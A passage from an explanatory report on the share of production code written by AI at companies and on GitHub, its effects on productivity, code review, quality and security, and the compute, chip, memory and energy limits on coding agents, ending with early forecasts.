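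Informal claims are less reliable. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company (Fortune, 2026). Four months later the official figure was "more than 80%", which suggests that the share was not close to 100%. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines, and nearer 90% if scripts that are run once and discarded are included.

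There is less public evidence on OpenAI. Fortune reports that an engineer there who posts as Roon has largely stopped writing code by hand, and one OpenAI team built a million-line product without hand-written code. Neither example shows what share of the whole company's code AI writes.

### Agents' first drafts on GitHub

GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers far more organisations. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that an agent wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, when the count reached 110 million. These are shares of all pull requests on the site, public and private, after GitHub removes spam and identifiable bots. Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) explains that GitHub describes the share as a minimum because it counts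 only the agents it can detect. A programmer who copies an agent's code into their own pull request may leave no trace of it.

The totals suggest that GitHub does miss some agents. It counted 110 million pull requests from agents in September, about six times the March count, so March had roughly 18 million. All other pull requests rose from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People may have written more by hand, but a rise of more than 80% is easier to explain if agents drafted part of it undetected.

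Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a separate tracker, found that 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests in the period to 27 September carried an agent's mark. It has no access to private projects, where companies keep most of their code, so it can't show whether GitHub's higher figure holds for businesses.

GitHub's data give two reasons to expect a lower share in long-lived business software. About 55% of commits (saved sets of edits) since June went to new projects, @IT reports. GitHub also detected AI in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in only 21–34% of those in Java, C# and C++, languages in which companies have a lot of old code.

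### Surveys and a detector of AI-written code

Surveys cover ordinary companies but rely on people's estimates. The JetBrains survey put AI's share of new code at 47%. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. The 979 who answered its question about AI's share estimated, on average, that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. All of them had used AI at work in the past year, so the average leaves out non-users, whose share would be zero.

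Hanover Research surveyed 200 managers at larger US companies already using AI in their engineering, on behalf of New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. EconoTimes reports that 67% of the managers, who were estimating other people's work, said AI generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of weekly code (refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does).

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code rather than rely on self-reports. Their examples of human work were Python functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description, so the detector learned from pairs of human and AI functions that did much the same thing. Given one random function of each kind, it rates the AI's as more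 likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

The team applied it to 5 million functions that 160,097 developers had published on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and less in China and Russia. The US estimate is close to Google's figure of just over a quarter at about the same time, which makes Google's figure more credible. But that figure is two years old and predates Claude Code and most other agents.

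The study offers an early sign that AI can write a large share of code without greatly increasing the amount of software produced. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and found that going from no AI code to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits per quarter. For experienced developers, the increase was 6.2%. Newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, yet showed no detectable gain. The real effects are probably larger, because the detector's errors make heavy and light users look more alike than they are.

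### Why the percentages differ

One small change at the online shop could yield very different percentages of AI-written code, depending on what is counted. Suppose a programmer writes 40 lines of code for partial refunds by hand, has an AI add 160 lines of tests, and opens the pull request herself. The shop's program had 10,000 lines before the change.

- Counting new lines, AI wrote 80%.
- Counting pull requests that an agent drafted, the share is zero.
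- Counting changes in which AI assisted, it is 100%.
- Counting all the code the shop now runs, AI wrote 1.6%.

Code completion also makes AI's share of the code harder to measure. If a programmer accepts a ten-line suggestion and then rewrites six of the lines, AI gets credit for ten lines if we count accepted suggestions, but only four if we count the finished code.

Surveys like Sonar's can also understate AI's share of code, because they average developers' answers without weighting them by how much code each person produces. If one developer writes 1,000 lines, 10% of them with AI, and a colleague writes 9,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, the average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of their combined code. The surveys' figures are therefore too low if the heaviest AI users produce the most code.

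| Source | Date | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Code AI generated | All new code at Google | Over 25% |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | Code AI generated and engineers approved | All new code at Google | 50% |
| Google | April 2026 | Code AI generated and engineers approved | All new code at Google | 75% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Code Claude wrote | Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% |
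| Anthropic | September 2026 | Contributions Claude wrote | All code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% |
| GitHub | March 2026 | Pull requests with a detected agent's first draft | All pull requests on GitHub | 17% |
| GitHub | September 2026 | Pull requests with a detected agent's first draft | All pull requests on GitHub | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | To 27 September 2026 | Pull requests with an agent's mark | A sample of public pull requests | 32.5% |
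| JetBrains | 2026 | Code AI generated | New code | 47% |
| Sonar | 2025 | Code AI generated or significantly assisted | Code each respondent contributed | 42% on average |
| New Relic | 2026 | Code AI generated or significantly refactored | A company's weekly output | 51–75%, according to 67% of managers |
| Daniotti and colleagues | End of 2024 | Functions the detector attributes to AI | New Python functions by US developers in public projects | 29% |

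AI's share of code can also be high simply because agents add extra code. If a team writes as much by hand as before and agents add three lines for each of its own, it will report 75%. Agents do produce a great deal of code. GitHub recorded 1.4 billion commits in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). The world's output of useful software almost certainly did not also grow two and a half times between August and September.

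On the second reading of "standard", AI writes most new code at Google and Anthropic. Industry-wide estimates from 2026 range from about a third to somewhat over half, but they use incompatible definitions. AI has written a much smaller share of the code now running, most of which is older.

### How much of the code people still check

None of these sources measures autonomy directly. Google's 75% counts only code that an engineer has approved. Rojas notes that an agent's pull request goes through the same review and merge process as any other, but on a project with one owner, that may just mean the owner clicks a button. According to Anthropic's prospectus, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but Infobae observes that the prospectus does not disclose how much code reaches production without human changes.

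If an engineer at Anthropic spent half an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take more than 22 hours a day. Some of the growth may be tests or machine-made files that nobody needs to read closely, but even so, this rough estimate suggests that people can't be reading most of the code as carefully as they did in 2024. Cherny's account supports this. He reported submitting 27 pull requests in a single day, all written by Claude with no edits by hand, which would be one every 22 minutes in a ten-hour day.

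The companies that rely most on coding agents probably already often merge code that nobody has checked line by line. These companies build the agents, know them well and can afford to run them. Business Standard reports that since April 2026, the Claude usage of Anthropic's own staff, valued at customer prices, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel. Few other businesses could spend as much on agents as on their whole workforce.

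### What 718 firms gained

Many businesses in other industries have adopted the same tools. The best evidence on what they gained comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), in which two Harvard economists followed work from the first edit to release. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams, supplied about 300 million records of work by 700,000 people at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover code changes, tasks in the task-tracking program Jira, and calendars.

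Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, since a fast-growing firm may buy new tools sooner. Suppose firm A starts using agents in January and firm B in July. By June, A's monthly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 and B's from 100 to 107. B's increase is an estimate of how much A's pull requests would have risen without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is 30 − 7 = 23 pull requests a month, or 23%. The full method combines many such comparisons across adoption dates.

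The result is right only if A would otherwise have grown as B did. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long each firm took to complete security checks, legal approval and trial runs, which plausibly has little to do with its growth. But if a firm rushed its approvals because it had a large project coming, the assumption would fail and AI would look more productive than it is.

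| Change after a firm adopts | Code assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small increase, could be chance | Small increase, could be chance |

All three coding effects are statistically significant for agents, but only the effect on commits is for assistants. The bottom row, completed Jira tasks, comes closest to what a business wants from its programmers, because a task counts as complete once its code is in production. The data rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks after a firm adopts agents, compared with a 30% increase in lines of code.

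Teams might have completed about as many tasks as before because each task had grown. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no significant effect on jobs. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

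They trace the missing output to code review. After a firm adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Code had become easier to write, but each change took up more of a colleague's time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that only part of the gain in coding reached released software.

These are averages over whole firms, including employees who didn't use the new tools, so those who did probably gained more. The data also stop in March 2026, when agents drafted 17% of GitHub's pull requests. Since then, that share has more than doubled and the models have improved.

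### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A simple limit explains much of this. If writing code takes a fraction f of the time needed to deliver a feature, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole delivery becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Amdahl's law limits how much delivery speeds up when only the writing of code gets faster. If writing code takes 30% of delivery time and becomes twice as fast, delivery speeds up by 1 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18 times. If writing becomes instant, delivery speeds up by 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, which is the most that faster writing alone can achieve.

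The gain is smaller if faster writing makes review slower. Take a feature that needs 100 hours, of which 30 go on writing code, 20 on review and 50 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing and release. Now let writing become instant:

| Hours of review | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | 70 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100 | None |

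Review delays can grow even if reviewers work at the same speed, because changes also wait in a queue. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and receives 80, with both arrivals and review times varying at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to approval is 1 / (100 − 80) of a week, or two hours of a 40-hour week. If agents raise the number of changes by 20%, to 96, the average becomes 1 / (100 − 96) of a week, or ten hours, which is five times as long. Beyond 100 changes a week, the backlog keeps growing until the team adds reviewers or relaxes its standards.

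The limit of 1.43 assumes that AI speeds up only the writing of code, and Anthropic's staff believe they have gone well past it. Their median estimate was that they produce about four times as much with Claude, at a time when each engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. To quadruple output, AI would have to cut the time the work takes by three quarters, so it would have to help with much more than writing code. The staff may be overestimating, as the developers in METR's first trial did, but even by their estimate, output grew much less than the amount of code.

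### Quality, security and failures

The rise in revisions that Chen and Stratton found suggests that agents' code reaches reviewers in a worse state, but it could have other causes. Reviewers may be stricter with code they know a machine wrote, and agents' changes tend to be broader. On GitHub, about 87% of agents' pull requests alter several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests. METR's test with project maintainers, also from 2026, avoided part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same bugs. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests.

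GitHub's merge figures are more favorable to agents. In February 2026, developers merged 83% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of other pull requests. By September the rate for agents had risen to 90%, while the rate for others stayed at about 86%, according to @IT. These figures do not contradict Chen and Stratton, because a change can need several revisions and still count as merged. The mix of projects also affects the rate, since someone experimenting alone in a new project has little reason to reject an agent's work.

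Volunteers who maintain free software have had a harder time, because strangers can send them agents' work with almost no effort. Early in 2026, GitHub said that the flood of poor contributions was overwhelming human attention the way a denial-of-service attack overwhelms a website with requests. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026) adds that maintainers could often write a replacement faster than they could repair the submission.

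Security flaws are harder to catch than ordinary bugs, because tests check that the program does what somebody asked for, while attackers look for behavior nobody considered. The shop's tests might confirm that returning the scarf refunds $18, but they would still pass if a customer could change the order number in her request and collect the refund on a stranger's coat.

The quantity of code makes this worse. If an engineer contributes 45 times as much code as before, the total number of flaws stays the same only if the number per line falls by 98%. GitHub's users are taking more precautions. GitHub's check for passwords and access keys about to be published by mistake ran 5.8 billion times in the year to September, about four times as often as in 2025. Developers also merged more than 30 million automatic updates to outside components, which often fix known weaknesses. These numbers measure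 effort, and would rise with the amount of code even if software were becoming less secure.

The volume of AI-written code may have caused one large failure in 2026. On 17 August, GitHub broke down for more than seven hours. Programmers around the world could not upload code, automatic tests hung and finished changes could not be deployed, according to *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元, which blames the mass of AI code in its headline. GitHub had to add 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year to keep up, according to Tom's Hardware. But it handled two and a half times as many commits in September as in August, so volume explains the breakdown only if GitHub added much of the new capacity in between.

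A failure is harder to blame on the quality of AI's code than on its quantity. At a company where AI writes 75% of new code, about 75% of the faults in new code would be in AI-written lines even if AI made errors at the same rate as people. A single outage traced to an agent's mistake is therefore little evidence of whether agents are more dangerous than programmers. Comparing the two requires the failure rate per change for each, adjusted for how risky the changes were. The errors that Anthropic's engineers caught while moving the Messages API to another language show what can get past a large test suite.

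### Whether AI can relieve the reviewers

AI can also review and test code. Use of AI-assisted review on GitHub grew by more than 90% in a year. Within about two months of its release, more than 264,000 people had tried a feature that splits a large change into a series of small ones. Maintainers use AI to sort incoming reports and find duplicates. Pichai reports that Google uses an agent called CodeMender to find and repair critical security flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to review code as well as write it.

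An AI reviewer helps to the extent that it catches mistakes that the writer and other reviewers miss. Suppose that 10 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault and that a human reviewer misses one fault in five, which lets two through. Adding an AI reviewer that also misses one in five, independently of the human, would cut that to 0.4 on average. If the AI misses exactly the same faults as the human, two still get through. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same faults, which is one reason to combine them with tests that run the code or with a reviewer from another company.

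An imperfect AI reviewer can still ease the bottleneck. If it handles routine changes well enough that a person reads only one change in four, a team that could review 100 changes a week can handle 400. This may already be happening to some extent. On GitHub, the share of agents' pull requests merged within two weeks rose between February and September, even as their number multiplied. A worsening shortage of reviewers should have lowered that share. Chen and Stratton's data end too early to show any such change.

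But teams can also merge faster by reviewing code less closely. Better code and weaker checking would both raise the merge rate, and the difference would show only later, in how often teams have to undo or repair what they merged. EconoTimes notes that GitHub's figures measure activity, not software quality, and Daniotti and colleagues leave quality to future research. Until someone tracks a large sample of agents' changes for months after release, a company that lets its agents review one another relies mainly on its own record of what went wrong.

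## Compute trends and hardware limits

Agents that write, test and review code need processors, which are scarce. AI systems needed years of growing compute to win programming contests, but they can now solve olympiad problems for a few dollars each. For production software, a hardware shortage could delay better models and make the best current ones expensive. It is unlikely to stop programmers from using AI, because most professionals already use it and their companies can afford to pay more for computation than most other users can.

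### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group updated on 5 November. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The other inputs grow more slowly:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading model | 5× |
| Cost of training it | 3.5× |
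| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× |

The first two rows are consistent, because spending 3.5 times as much at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. Most of developers' extra compute has therefore come from higher spending, and the rest from better chips.

Training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. It has done so partly because training runs have become longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The other cause is that leading laboratories have taken a larger share of the world's chips. They can still increase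 their share, since Epoch AI finds that other users hold most AI compute. Once they no longer can, their training compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

These figures leave out improvements in algorithms, which let a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Together with a fivefold annual increase in compute, this has the same effect as increasing compute 17.5-fold each year with unchanged algorithms. Measured in doublings, about 56% of this progress comes from more compute and 44% from better algorithms.

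OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to develop o3, so outsiders can't determine exactly how much extra compute improved its contest scores. Once strong models existed, though, others could copy their skill with much less compute. Nvidia used 64 processors to fine-tune the small model that reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems. But even at Nvidia, which designs the processors, Ficek and colleagues skipped reinforcement learning for their large model because it would have exceeded their compute budget.

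### The compute in one olympiad run

Nvidia's system for the 2026 IOI wrote up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem, with up to 200 in each of the first four rounds and up to 1,000 in the fifth. On the 2025 problems, the model's answers averaged 84,244 tokens, including its reasoning. At that length, the system would have used at most about 150 million tokens per problem, or 910 million for the whole olympiad. The real number is probably lower because some problems may not have needed every round, although answers to the 2026 problems may have been longer.

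A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to write a token. With 55 billion active parameters, the contest run's 910 million tokens took about 10^20 operations, not counting the work of relating each token to the earlier text. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. By this estimate, the contest run took about one five-millionth as much computation as Grok 4's training, though that is still a very large amount for a student's laptop.

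Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once. In tests, each could produce 736.8 tokens a second, so together they could in principle produce 560,000 a second. At that rate, 150 million tokens would take four and a half minutes, and the three problems in a five-hour session would take less than 14 minutes.

The system couldn't work that fast, because a language model has to finish one token before starting the next, and the processors have to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read at most 576,000 gigabytes a second. When the rack serves many users together, it can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. By Epoch's formula,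 ideal hardware would need about 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 100 users, and 1.27 seconds to do the same for 800. Serving eight times as many users takes only 38% longer, but a user who had the rack to themselves wouldn't get an answer much faster.

Nvidia doesn't report the generation speed for a single answer. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest speed users accept, an average answer would take 40 minutes. GenCorrect can't start a round until it has the scores from the previous one, so five rounds would take three hours and 20 minutes. The contest also allowed only one submission a minute, which adds about ten minutes per round and brings the total to over four hours. At 100 tokens a second, the total would be about two hours.

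More processors would have helped little in the early rounds, because three problems with 200 candidates each make 600 answers, fewer than one per processor at the peak allocation. The extra hardware was more useful in the last round, when Nvidia could generate 1,000 candidates per problem in parallel.

### What a solved problem costs

By November 2026, anyone could buy better olympiad results than Nvidia's for the price of a meal. Vals AI lists the average cost of one attempt at each of 18 IOI problems:

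| Model | Score | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 | 8.2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 | 0.96 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 | 0.97 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 | 4.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | $7.98 | 4.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.33% | $16.48 | 16.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.56% | $0.20 | 4.5 million |

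At these prices, Gemini 4 Argon can do a six-problem olympiad for about $32, and GPT-6.1 Sol can come close to full marks for less than $8. Nvidia hasn't published the cost of its run. If all 760 processors had worked for the full ten hours at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour each, the run would have cost $38,000.

Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on its AtCoder win in December 2025, including roughly $1,000 for 4,773 calls to two commercial models. This is 40 times what it costs to run Argon on an olympiad, but the comparison is rough because a developer in a heuristic contest can always spend more to look for a better answer.

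Prices for the same skill have fallen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol was available by June 2026, and five months later GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher at 16% of the cost, mostly because it used less than a quarter as many tokens. The average price per token fell by only about 27%, so cheaper chips can't be the main explanation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) fits an exponential decline to the price of reaching a given score on several kinds of test, including SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI has found that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, which is too wide a range for forecasting any particular task.

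This makes repeated attempts affordable for everyday programming. Ten attempts at $1.26 each cost $12.60, about the same as 15 minutes of a programmer's time at the $50 an hour METR paid in its second trial. The online shop could have an agent write ten versions of its refund feature, but paying someone to read them all would cost far more than producing them.

A company's bill can rise even as the price per task falls. If each task costs a fifth as much but programmers delegate 20 times as many, the company spends four times as much. Something like this is happening at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

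### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply the data, and packaging that joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. This eased the shortage, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) still listed packaging among the bottlenecks in November 2026.

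Memory then became the tighter limit. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, so they could no longer get much more by outbidding other buyers. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production, which also goes into phones and computers, so they still have room to outbid phone makers. But Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint as new AI chips move to the most advanced production lines.

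In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. On 2 December 2026, the market research firm IDC said it expected no relief before the second half of 2028, as Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports. AI orders and long-term contracts already take up about half of memory makers' capacity. New factories should start production in 2028, but IDC expects them to supply AI and other servers first because those sales are more profitable.

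The shortage therefore hurts phone buyers more than AI companies. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that IDC expects phone shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027, the lowest since 2012, while some large cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 and 2031. AI companies still have to pay more for memory, which made up about two thirds of the component cost of their chips by the end of 2025, but memory makers are moving capacity towards them.

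### Electricity, money and physics

The IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use by 2030 under current policies, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 114 gigawatts. It expects AI to account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now supply, and the IEA expects that developers won't build all of them. Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

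The IEA also tracks 93 data centres built for AI. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts once they are complete, which would take about 11 months at the recent pace. To keep up that pace afterwards, developers would need many more sites, each with a grid connection or its own power plant. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites that open in late 2028 need to be under construction now.

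Individual data centres are also growing more slowly than training runs. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site would slightly more than double each year. Developers can avoid this limit by training one model across several sites, but the sites then have to exchange data over long distances.

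A shortage of money may slow training before a shortage of electricity does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. That is an increase of at least 30% in a year, while the cost of training a leading model grows by 250%. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, one would cost $150 billion in four years. Investors will pay for that only if revenue grows to match. Spending has kept rising so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

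The physical limit on chips' energy efficiency is much more distant. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so each operation takes roughly 7 × 10^−13 joules. If an operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take 37 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year, though ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving well before then.

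### How a slowdown would affect time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues calculated what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Their model starts from

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A measures how good the algorithms are. They assume that algorithms improve mainly through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, this gives

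growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute,

where λ reflects how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a laboratory's compute, everything on the right-hand side grows with total compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute's exponential growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

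The researchers checked one part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained inefficiently for their size. The researchers don't consider this decisive because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the highest compute levels.

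They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer at higher reliability because AI would reach that standard later, so more of the remaining progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

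Those dates already look too late. They are based on horizons doubling every seven months, but by November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

The faster progress is also evidence against the model, because growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Globaia reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping researchers, though with substantial uncertainty. When METR includes other companies' models, the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times.

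Whitfill and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assumption. In their main model, a shortage of researchers never holds back algorithms, so AI that does research adds nothing. They say the model would fail if AI began rapidly improving its own software without more hardware. Their argument still has some force, because AI agents doing research also run on chips and their ideas need testing. If compute became scarce, the agents would compete with the experiments for it.

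A rough calculation of how much this disagreement matters compares the proportional model with one in which algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of what happens to compute. It starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months and the growth rates above.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (as now) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
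| 2.5× (the growth of chip sales) | 6.3 months | 4.7 months |
| None | Horizon stops growing | 8.2 months |

The two models' predictions differ completely if compute stops growing, but nobody expects that soon. If laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as chip sales, going from week-long to month-long tasks would take 9 to 13 months instead of about 7. That is a modest delay for the claim about production software, particularly as many companies don't yet make full use of the models they have.

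### Serving 30 million programmers

A developer trains a model once, but needs more chips to run it as more people use it and their tasks get longer. A chip shortage could make the best models too expensive for routine work even if developers had no trouble training them.

Epoch AI estimated how much text a model like Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, could produce on the world's newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the input, because the model keeps in memory a record of all the text it has processed and uses that record to generate each new token.

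| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens the chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Coding agents process a lot of text because they have to read existing files and the results of earlier steps. Epoch AI cites data suggesting that a typical coding agent request is 25,000 tokens, though long sessions can run to several hundred thousand. SemiAnalysis reports that long sessions of this kind now make up most of AI providers' traffic.

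There are about 30 million professional programmers. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million written tokens a day. If every programmer used that much, they would need around 350 million tokens a second, which the chips could supply even in the bottom row. Some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, all programmers together would need 8.7 billion tokens a second. That is more than the chips could supply at 25,000 tokens read and 17 times what they could supply at 128,000.

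The existing hardware was therefore enough for every programmer to use AI, but not for all of them to run agents on large code bases all day. The same chips also had to serve users who weren't programmers.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, which would widen any shortfall almost ninefold in two years. The demand figure is uncertain, partly because it mixes large and small models. Supply for agents has since grown faster than estimated. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for such work had risen 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that software changes raised one model's output on the same hardware 2.7-fold in six months. None of these gains matches the estimated tenfold growth in demand.

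If demand exceeds supply for long, prices rise or providers have to ration. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at busy hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Epoch AI expects the largest models to be used increasingly for work that justifies a high price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models. The smaller models are improving quickly enough that today's best results may be cheap within a year or so.

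TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips. If its factories suddenly stopped, developers would soon struggle to train larger models, but the chips already installed would keep running existing models, and companies could move processors from training to serving.

A lasting shortage of computing power would limit how independently AI writes software more than how widely it is used. A programmer who asks an occasional question needs little computation, but a company that replaces human reviewers may have one agent write the code, several others check it, and all of them start again when a test fails. The online shop could still afford to have AI write its refund feature, but it might run the reviewing agents overnight, when capacity is cheaper, or use a smaller model that misses more errors.

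## Forecasts of when AI will routinely write production code

Company leaders have tended to expect AI to take over writing code sooner than it did, while AI surpassed several careful forecasts of its test performance within months. Unresolved forecasts range from 2027 to the late 2030s, partly because they are for different milestones.

### Welsh, Hüttel and Scott

In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor, predicted in "The End of Programming" that writing programs would die out for all but specialised uses. He gave no date. He expected trained models to replace most programs, a more radical change than AI writing code. An online shop, for example, would have no refund code. A model would read each customer's request and decide how much to refund.

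Welsh was right that programmers would hand over much of the code-writing to AI. So far, however, the number of programs has grown, and AI has produced enormous amounts of ordinary code that businesses run as they always have.

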